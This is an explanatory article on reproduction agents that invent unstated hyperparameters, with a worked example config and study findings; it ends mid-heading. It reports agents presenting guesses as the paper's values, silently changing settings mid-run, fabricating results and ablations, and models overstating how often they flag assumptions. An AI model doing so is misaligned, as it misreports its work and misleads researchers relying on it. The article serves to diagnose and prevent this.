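# Invented experimental settings in AI paper reproduction, and how to keep configurations faithful to the source paper

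## What a configuration contains and what counts as a fabricated setting

Reproducing a machine learning paper means running its experiment again and comparing the results with the published ones. People have long done this by hand. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes how one researcher attempted to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162. AI agents now do this work too. A reproduction agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and access to graphics processors (GPUs), that reads a paper, writes code for its experiment, runs the code and reports the results. The source paper is the paper the agent works from, including the appendices and tables.

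Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a public challenge that ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine learning conference. In its instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face asks them to read the paper, test their code in a small local run, run a larger experiment where feasible, and log the exact command with its output. Agents must attempt the reproduction even when the authors have released no code.

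How often agents succeed depends a good deal on what the authors released. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, with one result to reproduce in each. The best success rate was 41% for papers with code, data and trained weights, 27% where the weights were missing, and 15% where the code was missing. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, report that agents working without the authors' code matched all 158 target results in twelve runs over four papers. However, the agents chose those results themselves and wrote the rule for accepting each one.

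The benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues gives the agent a target result but not the settings that produced it. For one paper, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a collection of satellite images. The agent has to use the paper, and anything else its authors released, to work out how to set up the experiment.

### Why every setting needs a value

A configuration is the set of named values that fixes how an experiment runs. It is often a file in YAML, a plain-text format with one name and one value per line. Each entry is a setting. Many settings are hyperparameters, meaning settings of the model or its training that people or a search procedure choose and that the model does not learn from data. Others concern the data or the final measurement. *Dude* (2026), a system that looks for discrepancies between papers and code, sorts the checkable content of a paper into six groups that give a fair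 idea of the range:

- the algorithm (the order of its steps)
- the model (architecture, initial weights)
- the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower (its terms and their weighting)
- the data (filtering, sampling, preprocessing)
- training (learning rate, batch size, number of epochs)
- evaluation (metrics, validation procedure)

Some agents write the file before any code, as does PaperCoder, the system that Seo, Baek and colleagues introduced in *Paper2Code* (2025).

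A program needs a value for every setting it uses. The line of code that updates a model multiplies by the learning rate, for example, so if that number is missing, the program either stops with an error or uses a fallback value. Code that PaperCoder generated uses 42 if the configuration has no random seed and 32 if it has no batch size. A fallback value that takes effect without appearing in the configuration is a silent default. The resolved configuration is the full set of values in force when the program runs, including silent defaults, so it has a value for every setting the program uses.

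Papers often omit details needed to reproduce their experiments. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 ICML papers against the papers' text. Experts had drawn up the requirements for an existing benchmark. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of them, and missing hyperparameters made up 26.2% of the gaps. Liu and colleagues attribute the gaps to papers being written to convince reviewers, which takes less detail than running the experiment. Hans and Bilionis list details that paper materials often lack, including random seeds, sampled training sets and preprocessing conventions.

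### A running example

This section and later ones use an invented paper as an example. In it, researchers fine-tune a language model, meaning that they continue training an existing model on new data, here 100,000 text examples. They report using the AdamW optimizer with a peak learning rate of 3e-5 (0.00003), linear warm-up over 6% of the steps, a total batch size of 256 on 8 GPUs, and three epochs.

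At each training step, the program computes the gradient on a batch of examples. The gradient indicates how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter the error. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. AdamW computes this update from running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and the learning rate scales the update. Under linear warm-up, the learning rate starts near zero and rises at a constant rate to its peak. One epoch is one pass through all the examples.

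Four more values follow by arithmetic:

- Examples per GPU at each step: 256 ÷ 8 = 32.
- Steps per epoch: 100,000 ÷ 256 = 390.625, rounded up to 391.
- Steps in all: 3 × 391 = 1,173.
- Warm-up steps: 6% of 1,173 = 70.38, rounded down to 70.

Even this arithmetic depends on small conventions. The figure of 32 is correct only if each GPU processes its share of the batch in one pass. The 390 full batches cover 99,840 examples, and the count of 391 includes the remaining 160 as a partial batch. A program that drops them runs 390 steps per epoch and 1,170 in all. Rounding the warm-up upwards gives 71 steps. None of this is likely to affect the result much, but two people who do the calculation differently will get different configurations from the same sentence, so the formula needs to be recorded with the value.

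The invented paper omits five settings that the program needs:

- Weight decay pulls the model's weights slightly towards zero at every step.
- The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and with it fixes, among other things, the order in which the examples come up.
- The sequence length is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the program keeps from each text.
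- Gradient clipping puts a ceiling on the size of the gradient in any one step.
- The schedule after warm-up determines what the learning rate does from step 70 onwards.

That last gap is wider than it looks. The learning rate might stay at its peak, fall to zero in a straight line, or fall along a cosine curve. Three quarters of the way through the remaining 1,103 steps it would be 3e-5 in the first case, 7.5e-6 in the second and about 4.4e-6 in the third. All three fit the paper's wording. (A real configuration would hold more entries than this. AdamW alone has three further constants, which the example leaves aside.)

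### Five honest statuses

Every value in a configuration has some origin, and there are five that an agent can honestly record.

| Status | Where the value comes from | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The source paper gives it for this experiment | Peak learning rate of 3e-5 |
| Derived | A recorded formula computes it from stated values | 1,173 steps in all |
| Borrowed | A named source other than the paper gives it, such as a cited work or the authors' code | A weight decay found in the authors' training script, had they released one |
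| Assumed | The agent or a person chose it without a source that fixes it, and the label says so | A seed of 42 |
| Unresolved | Nobody has chosen a value yet | The sequence length, while the agent is still looking |

A value's provenance record is a note of its status, the location of the source and, if there is one, a quotation.

The distinction between stated and borrowed values matters even when the other source is the authors' own code, because the code and the paper can disagree. Salunkhe and colleagues found that for 7 of their 100 papers, the released configuration file or model description gives a different setting from the paper. An agent that copies such a value and marks it as stated hides the conflict. But borrowing is sometimes the only way to find out what a paper means. In *ReproAgent*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) mention papers that refer to a benchmark's "standard" data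 augmentation (systematic alterations of the training data) when the standard version exists only in somebody's code.

When a paper leaves out a detail, Hans and Bilionis have their agent record it as a question, along with the assumption that answers it, the check that tests the assumption, and the evidence for the final choice. Hu and colleagues have their agent include a list of the choices it inferred with every file it generates.

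An unresolved setting needs a value before the program can run, so this status is normally temporary, but work can also end with the setting unresolved. In Hans and Bilionis's workflow, the agent cannot count a result as matched if a necessary detail stays unavailable, and it records the reason.

### When a value becomes a fabrication

A fabricated setting is a value without support in the source paper that someone presents as if the paper gave it. Both parts of the definition are necessary. Here is what a careless agent might write for the invented paper:

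```yaml
# Training settings from the paper
data:
  train_examples: 100000
  max_sequence_length: 512
optimizer:
  name: adamw
  peak_learning_rate: 3.0e-5
  weight_decay: 0.01
  max_gradient_norm: 1.0
schedule:
  warmup_steps: 70
  after_warmup: linear_decay_to_zero
training:
  epochs: 3
  num_gpus: 8
  batch_size_per_gpu: 32
  total_steps: 1173
  seed: 42
```

The file would run, and a reader without the paper could not tell which of its 13 values are fabricated. Five are in the paper (the number of examples, the optimizer, the peak learning rate, the epochs and the GPUs). Three are derived, and the paper supports them, though the file should show the formulas. The other five are fabricated: the sequence length of 512, the weight decay of 0.01, the gradient clipping threshold of 1.0, the linear learning rate decay and the seed of 42.

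Changing the numbers would not help. The line for weight decay becomes honest like this:

```yaml
  weight_decay: 0.01  # assumed; the paper gives no value
```

Labelling the value as an assumption doesn't change how the program behaves, but it lets anyone question the value. Without the label, even a correct guess can be a fabrication. If the original experiment did use 0.01, the unlabelled line matches the experiment but wrongly implies that the paper states the value. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, which would be hard to establish for a language model.

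An unlabelled guess can mislead even when the file makes no claim about where its values come from. People read a file that accompanies a reproduction as the paper's set-up unless something tells them otherwise, and the agent's report usually encourages them to. The case for labelling is weaker for settings such as the seed, where experienced readers expect an arbitrary number. But a label takes only a few words, and leaving it out can make a failed reproduction much harder to diagnose. When the result fails to match, the guessed values are the first ones to check, and readers won't think to check a guess that they take for the paper's own value. Hugging Face applies the same principle to whole experiments. An agent may run a reduced version when the real one is infeasible, provided that it labels the run "toy" and does not present it as a full reproduction.

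*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software agents, distinguishes hallucination from reward hacking. Agents hallucinate when they add a requirement that nobody gave them, such as a rule that silently drops duplicate refund requests. They reward hack when they exploit a gap in the requirements or tests to get a good score with a shortcut. A fabricated weight decay is a hallucination, because the agent adds a setting to the source paper's specification and need not gain anything by doing so.

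### Errors that resemble fabrication

Four other failures can leave a reproduction with wrong settings or wrong numbers, and they call for different remedies.

An agent can misread a stated value. If it takes the example's total batch of 256 as the batch on each GPU, the real total becomes 2,048, an epoch shrinks from 391 steps to 49, and the whole run shrinks from 1,173 steps to 147. In *HyperPIE*, a study of how to extract hyperparameters from papers automatically, Saier, Ohta and colleagues (2023) point out that authors report them densely, with two symbols and two numbers in one sentence that ends in "respectively". A misread value, unlike a fabricated one, comes from a passage in the paper, so rereading that passage exposes the mistake. In their review step, Hu and colleagues label roughly this case "inconsistent-with-source" and keep it separate from "missing".

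A value can also be read correctly but belong to a different experiment. Papers commonly report several experiments, and if the invented paper included a small side study with a learning rate of 1e-4, that number would appear in the text but be wrong for the main run. Saier and colleagues attach a context to any value that holds only under certain conditions, such as "during fine-tuning". Their annotators marked only 44 contexts against 662 values, which suggests that the text beside a number often does not state such conditions. In the benchmark by Salunkhe and colleagues, "wrong experiment" was the main failure in 46 of 400 runs. That label applies to whole runs, so it is unclear how many failed because of a single misplaced setting.

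Sometimes an agent starts with the correct configuration but changes a setting during the run without reporting it. Yu, Xu and colleagues found this in 6 of the 30 runs they examined in *Beyond Execution* (2026).

Inventing results is also different from inventing settings, because it concerns an experiment's output rather than its inputs. Human reviewers of AI-written papers in *MLReplicate* (2026) complained of fabricated results and of ablation studies (tests that remove one component at a time) that never took place. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) counted unsupported content of all kinds in papers written by coding agents, and found an average of 0.9 to 4.7 instances per paper in the experiments section, depending on the agent and model. When a setting is fabricated, an experiment does take place and the measured number can be genuine, but the experiment differs somewhat from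 the one in the paper.

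## Why agents invent settings even when told not to

An agent can fill a configuration with made-up values even when its instructions forbid it. The values come from common settings that the language model learned in training. Three things push the agent to use them: file formats that require a value for every field, instructions to deliver complete code that runs, and scoring that gives a guess more credit than an admitted gap.

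### Common values learned in training

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far. Its training data include many configuration files and training scripts, and those that use AdamW often set weight decay to 0.01, partly because that is the default in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. When the model writes a configuration for the invented paper and reaches `weight_decay`, 0.01 is therefore a likely continuation, even though the paper never mentions weight decay. If the paper gave a value, the model would usually write that value instead.

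Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found signs of this habit in deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. They took complete questions from three benchmarks and removed or blurred details such as the period, the population or a technical term. Then they tried to trace the words in the agents' search queries to the question, earlier searches or documents already retrieved. With details missing, fewer of the words came from the question and, in most comparisons, more could not be traced to any of these sources. Wen and colleagues take the untraced words as a sign that the agents were drawing on their training. The evidence is indirect, since a synonym for a word in the question would also count as untraced.

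Learned guesses are often good, which makes them harder to notice. One question asked how activation with sodium hydroxide improves zeolite, a mineral, for cleaning biogas. Wen and colleagues changed "sodium hydroxide" to "a base" and "zeolite" to "a mineral adsorbent". The agent wrote about sodium hydroxide and zeolites anyway, and its score against the original question rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Another question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, the agent wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agent filled the gap with something typical both times, but it matched what the user had meant only in the first case.

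*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models do badly on arbitrary facts. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can reliably get a birthday right only if it appears often enough in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Experimental settings differ in the same way. A gradient clipping threshold of 1.0 is a reasonable guess because so many experiments use it. A seed is close to arbitrary, so other researchers' choices are little help in guessing it, and a seed that was never published doesn't appear in the training data at all.

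### File formats that need a value under every name

Developers often fix the names in a configuration file beforehand so that the code can find each value. Some also check the file against a schema, which lists the required names and the type of value each one takes. If the schema requires a number for weight decay, the entry "the paper does not say" fails the check. Developers can even restrict a model's output to text that fits the schema, which forces the model to produce a number whether or not the paper gives one.

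YAML can represent an empty value as null, but a program that expects a number will usually stop with an error when it gets null. The same happens if the setting is left out and the code has no default. Writing 0.01 with a comment such as "assumed; the paper gives no value" avoids the error, but standard YAML loaders discard comments, so a program that reads the file and writes out a new copy will keep the number and lose the label. JSON, another common configuration format, doesn't allow comments.

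This argument is based on how the formats work rather than on an experiment, but it suggests that a model can report a gap only if the file has a place to record it.

### Instructions to deliver complete code that runs

People who ask for a reproduction usually tell the agent that they want code that runs, and they may also tell it not to make anything up. These two instructions agree for the invented paper's learning rate but conflict for its weight decay, because the program needs a value and the paper doesn't give one. The agent can leave the value out and deliver incomplete code, or make one up and break the second instruction. The best option is to put in a value and label it as an assumption, but if the instructions don't mention labels, the agent has to do this unprompted.

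Many models handle such conflicts badly. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each. A simulated user answered the agents' questions, and another language model classified each run on 23 aspects of behaviour. When the user's requirements could not all be met, the larger GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Qwen's and especially Google's models more often gave an answer that broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. The equivalent in paper reproduction is a complete configuration file with an invented weight decay and no comment marking it as invented.

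Fourteen of the models explained the conflict and offered an alternative in 42.8% of cases on average. When Song and colleagues asked these models how they typically behave in such cases, all 140 answers picked that option. A model's assurance that it will point out a conflict is therefore weak evidence that it will.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

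Suppose a grader scores a configuration for the invented paper in this way, and the agent's best guess for the weight decay, 0.01, has a 50% chance of matching what the authors used. The expected scores are:

- Guess 0.01: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 points.
- Answer "not stated": 0 points.

The guess also wins when it is poor. If a seed of 42 has a 10% chance of being right, writing it down is worth 0.1 points on average, and admitting the gap is still worth nothing. With chances of 40% for the sequence length, 60% for the clipping threshold and 50% for the linear schedule, an agent that guesses all five missing settings can expect 2.1 points. An honest agent gets none. (These chances are made up for the example.)

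Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and putting the rule in the test's instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with a chance *p* of being right is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guess for the weight decay is now worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the agent does better to admit the gap. A value with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the agent should still give it.

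A model does not need to make any such calculation when it writes a configuration. The scores affect it earlier, when developers train models on rewards and choose between versions by benchmark results, and habits that raise scores tend to survive. Training only on tasks with complete instructions may have a similar effect, because the model gets no practice in reporting missing information. Wen and colleagues note that developers typically train and test deep research agents on complete questions.

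The quiz is an imperfect model of a configuration because "I don't know" can be the final answer in a quiz, but a program has to run with some weight decay. The honest choice is then a labelled guess, but a grader that looks only at the value gives 0.01 the same 0.5 points with or without the label. A reproduction benchmark that checks only the final result has the same weakness. The label could even lower the score if a grader takes it as a sign of unfinished work. It would make more sense to deduct points when the agent presents a value as the paper's and the paper doesn't support it than to deduct them for every wrong value, which would also punish assumptions that the agent had to make and openly labelled.

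### How PaperCoder combines these pressures

Several of these causes can act in one system, as in PaperCoder, which Seo and colleagues built to turn a machine learning paper into a code repository. PaperCoder works in three stages, each with its own prompts to a language model.

In the planning stage, the model summarises the methods and experiments in an overall plan, designs the repository's architecture, works out the logic and order of the files, and writes the configuration as a YAML file. In the analysis stage, it goes through the planned files one at a time and describes what each must do. In the coding stage, it writes the files in order, with the paper, the plans, the configuration, the analyses and the code written so far as input.

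When the model writes the configuration, it works from the paper and three documents it wrote earlier. Seo and colleagues designed it this way so that each step could build on the last. But this also means a number suggested in the overall plan can end up in the configuration even though nothing in the paper supports it.

The configuration prompt includes the instruction "DO NOT FABRICATE DETAILS". The coding prompt also forbids fabricating configuration values, but it adds "ALWAYS SET A DEFAULT VALUE". The model can follow all of these instructions when the paper states a setting. The hypothetical paper doesn't state its weight decay, so the instructions conflict, and there are two likely outcomes.

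The model may obey the ban on invented settings and leave weight decay out of the configuration. The coding prompt then requires a default, so the model writes code that uses 0.01 when the configuration has no entry for weight decay. The invented value still takes effect as a silent default in the code. PaperCoder's generated code contains fallback values of this kind.

In the other, the model breaks the ban and writes 0.01 into the configuration. The coding step must treat that file as the authority on settings, and its own ban on fabrication discourages the model from departing from it. The second ban therefore helps keep the invented value in the code, because it checks consistency with the configuration and not whether the configuration matches the paper.

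Seo and colleagues tested whether PaperCoder improves when the model checks and revises its own planning and analysis documents, a method called self-refinement. They used 30 papers, ten from each of three machine learning conferences, and had a language model rate six kinds of output on a scale up to 5.

| Output | Score without self-refinement | Score with self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | 4.67 | 4.87 |
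| Architecture design | 3.20 | 3.96 |
| Logic design | 4.09 | 4.38 |
| Configuration file | 2.93 | 3.93 |
| Analysis of the files | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Code | 3.39 | 3.89 |

The configuration file had the lowest score at first and gained the most. Seo and colleagues did not measure fabrication, so we can't conclude from the scores that self-refinement removed invented settings. What follows is an interpretation of how they prompted and scored the model.

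Self-refinement begins with a verifier, a prompt under which the model criticises its draft. Under the verifier's rubric, a more complete configuration is better, and the seed is one of the entries that count towards completeness. The rubric does not require the passage in the paper that supports each value. For the invented paper, a configuration with the eight supported values and the five fabricated ones would rate higher on completeness than one with only the eight supported values. A revision that added the fabricated values could therefore count as an improvement.

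The final ratings don't rule this out either. Seo and colleagues gave the judge the original authors' code for comparison, so a guessed value that happened to match the code could raise the score even though the paper never states it. The first score of 2.93 is just as ambiguous, because some files may have scored badly when the model obeyed the ban and left gaps.

A more favourable possible explanation for the gain is that the first drafts missed values the paper does state, perhaps in an appendix, and the revision added them. Both kinds of change could have happened in the same file. Separating them would require counting the unsupported values in each configuration before and after the revision.

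In another experiment, Seo and colleagues added PaperCoder's steps one at a time on 30 ICML papers, and adding the configuration file barely changed the average score for the whole repository. The average went from 3.60 to 3.66 when the judge had the authors' code for reference, and from 4.50 to 4.45 when it had only the paper. Individual papers' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so changes this small could easily be chance.

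That result could mean that the file added little to what the model had already put in its plans, or that the judge paid little attention to settings. The judge sorts problems into high, medium and low severity, and its instructions list an incorrect learning rate schedule as an example of low severity. A repository could therefore use the wrong schedule and still score well, even though the choice of schedule in the invented paper can change the learning rate late in training nearly sevenfold.

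A judge that sees only the paper also can't check values the paper omits. Under that protocol, PaperCoder's repositories for the ICML papers scored 4.73 and the authors' own repositories scored 4.80. The close scores may reflect good code, but they are weak evidence that the settings agree.

Seo and colleagues report that many of the errors in the generated code came from data processing, and that papers often describe data formats, preprocessing and loading too loosely. This fits the idea that gaps in the paper become errors in the code, but it doesn't show how many of the errors were invented values.

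Most of these experiments used o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and current models would probably score higher. But they would face the same conflict between the prompts. Asking the agent to label its assumptions would resolve it.

### What agents do when information is missing

An agent that notices a gap can ask the user, make an assumption and flag it, or continue without flagging anything. Three studies from 2026 measured how often agents do each of these. None involved reproducing papers, so the rates indicate agents' general habits and don't measure how often they invent settings.

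Wen and colleagues come closest to measuring all three responses. They tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and two fairly small models trained for deep research, DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR. The table gives the results for questions from which they removed or blurred every kind of detail they looked for. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
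|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Every agent carried on without any sign of noticing in more than half of the cases, except DR Tulu-8B on one benchmark. A language model labeled the responses using the agents' reasoning and answers, and its labels closely matched people's on a sample of 192 responses. The two agents trained for deep research almost never asked. That fits the explanation that training on complete questions discourages asking, but the comparison can't confirm it because GPT-5.4 differs from them in other ways too.

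Wen and colleagues found no significant fall in the share of the agents' cited documents that supported the claims attached to them, even for the vaguest questions. But the answers met the needs behind the original questions less well. The agents had written well-sourced reports on somewhat different subjects. A reproduction with a fabricated setting can go wrong in much the same way.

In three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents tended to notice the larger gaps, where any assumption was riskier, and this seems plausible. The result is not a reason to leave labels out of a configuration, since their purpose is to show which settings are guesses.

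In a broader study, Song and colleagues found that when necessary information was missing, agents went ahead with a flagged assumption in 35.5% of cases, averaged over 14 models. The remaining cases include agents that asked, silently left something out, or treated a guess as fact. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled the gap without asking or saying so.

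The study's judge looked only at an agent's response to the first important gap in each task. An agent that labelled its assumed weight decay and then invented the seed, the sequence length and the schedule without saying so would therefore count as one that flags its assumptions. The models also overstated how often they flag assumptions. When Song and colleagues asked them how they usually handle missing information, 62.1% of the answers were that they flag their assumptions, but the observed rate was 35.5%.

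The third study suggests that agents ask for clarification mainly when missing information stops them from working. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred information in 48 computer tasks about the goal, the context (such as which inputs to use) or the constraints (such as which data are off limits). They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tool calls, with three runs for every combination and 20,160 runs in total. Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when context was missing and 4.9% when constraints were missing.

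The completion rates help explain the pattern. When the instructions omitted the goal, agents completed only 13.8% of runs. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents completed 77.5%, about the same as the 77.0% they completed with full instructions. But only 4.7% of the runs without stated constraints complied with them, and none both completed the task and complied. The agents couldn't be expected to follow constraints they hadn't been given, but they could finish without them and rarely asked about them.

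A missing weight decay value has the same effect. It would probably count as missing context under the definitions of Huang and colleagues, but it doesn't delay the work as a missing goal does. Any plausible number lets the training run finish and produce a result, so the agent gets no error message.

How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over all the incomplete conditions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. One DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. So the model alone doesn't determine how often an agent asks, and developers of reproduction agents may be able to raise the rate. Asking is of limited use when an agent works alone overnight or the paper's authors don't reply, because the agent then has to choose a value itself, and flagging that choice matters more.

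### Why a ban in the prompt is weak

Song and colleagues came close to testing whether agents that fill gaps out of habit will stop when told to. They told two of Google's open models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B, to leave out any part of an answer that depended on a missing detail. The models were not to ask about the detail, explain the omission or make an assumption to fill the gap. The larger model left the part out in 11.6% of judgements, up from 1.6% without the instruction. The smaller model's rate stayed at 1.6%.

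The same models followed some other instructions almost perfectly. When told to use decorative symbols throughout their answers, they did so in 98.4% and 96.5% of judgements. This was probably easier because a model can add symbols to any answer, but it must notice that a detail is missing before it can leave out what depends on it. A model must also notice missing settings to obey a ban on inventing them, and how well models find gaps in a method description is a separate problem.

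The low rates overstate the failure somewhat. They include tasks in which no necessary information was missing, so 100% may have been impossible. They also count only silent omissions, so a model that left something out and explained why would not count as following the instruction. The experiment shows that an explicit instruction can have little effect, but it tested only two fairly small models from one family, so it doesn't show how the strongest models would respond to "do not fabricate".

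Imitating a better-behaved model didn't help either. After Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on 258 runs by Claude Opus 5, it handled missing information, if anything, less like Opus than before. They tested enough behaviours that a change of this size could be due to chance.

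## Listing what the paper states and what it leaves out

An agent can notice missing settings more reliably if it lists every setting the experiment needs before looking for any values. It then searches the paper for each setting and records whether the paper states it.

### Starting from what the experiment needs

If an agent builds a configuration by reading the paper from beginning to end and writing down each value, it will miss the settings the paper leaves out. The list will still look finished because every entry has a value. The invented paper doesn't mention weight decay, so nothing prompts the agent to add it. The agent notices the gap only when it writes the code that creates the optimizer, and by then the easiest way to carry on is to write 0.01.

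A list of the settings an experiment needs has an entry for weight decay before anyone looks for the value in the paper. If the search finds nothing, the entry stays empty and the gap is visible. A list of only the settings found in the paper would omit weight decay in that case, and the gap would be easy to miss.

To write the list, the agent can work backwards from the result it has to reproduce. A reported accuracy needs a metric, test examples and a trained model. The trained model needs a starting model, training data, a loss, an optimizer and a point at which training stops. Each of these has its own settings, which library documentation can help identify. PyTorch's version of AdamW, for example, accepts a learning rate, two constants for the running averages, a small constant that prevents division by zero, and a weight decay. The invented paper gives only the learning rate, so the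 other four would silently take their default values if nobody listed them.

Checklists for authors are another starting point. The Association for Computational Linguistics' *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference covers the definition of the evaluation measure, the number of training and evaluation runs, and the bounds for each hyperparameter in a search.

A list of hyperparameters alone would be too short. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciReplicate-Bench*, compared the descriptions of 100 algorithms in 36 language-processing papers with the authors' code. They sorted the missing information into four kinds:

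- hyperparameters and other configuration, such as the batch size
- tricks for numerical stability, such as how the code handles division by zero
- implementation logic, such as how the authors split the data
- coding strategy, such as the rule for stopping training early

Standard lists also can't include settings specific to a paper's new method. To find those, the agent has to go through the method and work out what each step needs to run. This part is the hardest to get right, because a setting the paper omits will go unnoticed unless the agent thinks to list it.

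### Searching for each setting

The agent next looks for each entry in the paper's text, tables, captions, footnotes and appendices, and then in the works the paper cites. Searching only the main text would miss many details. Among the gaps Liu and colleagues counted in 23 papers, 1,313 were details given only through a cross-reference and 499 were details shown only in a figure.

Agents may need a reminder to check the cited works. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, agents searched the paper about 318 times on average over the 100 tasks, and the cited literature only 44 times. The paper was probably often enough. But if it states that it follows the training procedure of an earlier work, the values may appear only in that work, and the agent should record them as borrowed.

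Authors also use different names for the same setting, so one search term is rarely enough. These are some terms for the five settings that the invented paper omits, with matches that could mislead an agent:

| Setting | Search terms | Misleading match |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | weight decay, regularisation, L2, λ | A λ that weights one term of the loss |
| Seed | seed, runs, averaged over | "Averaged over three runs", which gives no seed |
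| Sequence length | maximum length, truncate, tokens, context | The longest text that the original model accepts |
| Gradient clipping | clip, gradient norm, maximum norm | Clipping of some other quantity, such as a reward |
| Schedule after warm-up | decay, anneal, cosine, linear, constant | "Linear warm-up", which covers only the first 70 steps |

The last row is easy to get wrong. An agent that searches for "linear" finds a sentence about the learning rate schedule, and may then record that the paper states a linear decay.

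Asking about one setting at a time may make a model more likely to report that it has found nothing. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written accounts of research, with any companion code, and asked it one question at a time. On 26 questions that the material didn't answer, the model scored 86.5% for declining to answer. It was worse at finding information that was there, scoring 67.8% on questions about configurations and implementation details for the 23 papers, although some of those details were in neither the paper nor the code.

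### The inventory for the invented paper

An accurate inventory lists the five made-up settings in the careless configuration as unresolved rather than assumed, because nobody has chosen values for them yet. Including AdamW's three other constants would bring the number of unresolved settings to eight.

The entry for weight decay might look like this:

```yaml
weight_decay:
  value: null
  status: unresolved
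  searched: [text, tables, captions, footnotes, appendices, cited works]
  terms: [weight decay, regularisation, L2, lambda]
```

The inventory is a separate file from the configuration, so the empty value can't stop the training program. The status has its own field, so it survives if a program rewrites the file. The last two lines show the reader whether someone searched and found nothing or nobody searched at all.

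A paper may state only part of a setting. The invented paper gives the learning rate schedule only up to step 70. It is best to list the warm-up and the rest of the schedule as separate entries, because a single "schedule" entry would have a supporting passage and look complete.

The inventory can grow during the work. If the agent later chooses a cosine curve for the rest of the schedule, it also needs a minimum learning rate, which may be zero or higher, and adds that to the inventory as a separate entry.

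### How much papers leave out

The 8,921 requirements that Liu and colleagues compared with the text of 23 papers come from PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce machine learning papers from the 2024 ICML conference. For each paper, experts broke the reproduction down into many small requirements that an agent has to meet. Coverage varied with the type of requirement:

| Type of requirement | Number | Fully specified | Partly specified | Absent |
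|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3,942 | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Running the code | 4,355 | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Analysing the results | 624 | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

The papers mentioned 95.6% of the requirements but fully specified fewer than half. An agent that only checks whether the paper mentions a topic will therefore miss most of the gaps, so it has to check whether the passage gives enough detail to determine the value.

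Coverage was worst for obtaining the data, where the papers fully specified only 5.4% of requirements and omitted 25.5%. For evaluation and metrics, they fully specified 30.0%, often naming a metric without explaining how the authors computed it. One paper accounts for 1,273 of the 8,921 requirements, but it didn't distort the overall result much, since the median paper fully specified 45.3% of its requirements.

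The experts wrote the requirements, but a language model judged whether the papers met them. It compared each requirement with an excerpt from the PDF and had to cite the passage behind its decision. If an excerpt left out the appendix that contained a value, the model could have marked the value as missing even though the paper stated it. About 64% of its labels had a high confidence rating.

The percentages in the breakdown by type of gap are shares of all gaps, not of requirements. Liu and colleagues list 538 missing web addresses as 5.5% of gaps, which implies a total of about 9,800. That is more than the number of requirements, and only about 4,870 requirements were incomplete, so the model must have assigned about two gaps to each incomplete requirement on average. The 2,558 missing hyperparameters make up 26.2% of the gaps. If the model counted missing hyperparameters at most once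 per requirement, about 53% of the incomplete requirements lacked one.

Xiang and colleagues tested how much such gaps matter by giving three models the information that was missing from the papers or didn't match the code. Contradictions between paper and code were much rarer than omissions. With this information, DeepSeek-V3 implemented 47 of the 100 algorithms correctly, up from 22. GPT-4o-mini (17 to 22) and o3-mini at its lowest reasoning setting (18 to 22) improved only slightly. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all three still failed on most of the algorithms, so missing information accounted for only some of their failures.

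### How well models find gaps without a list

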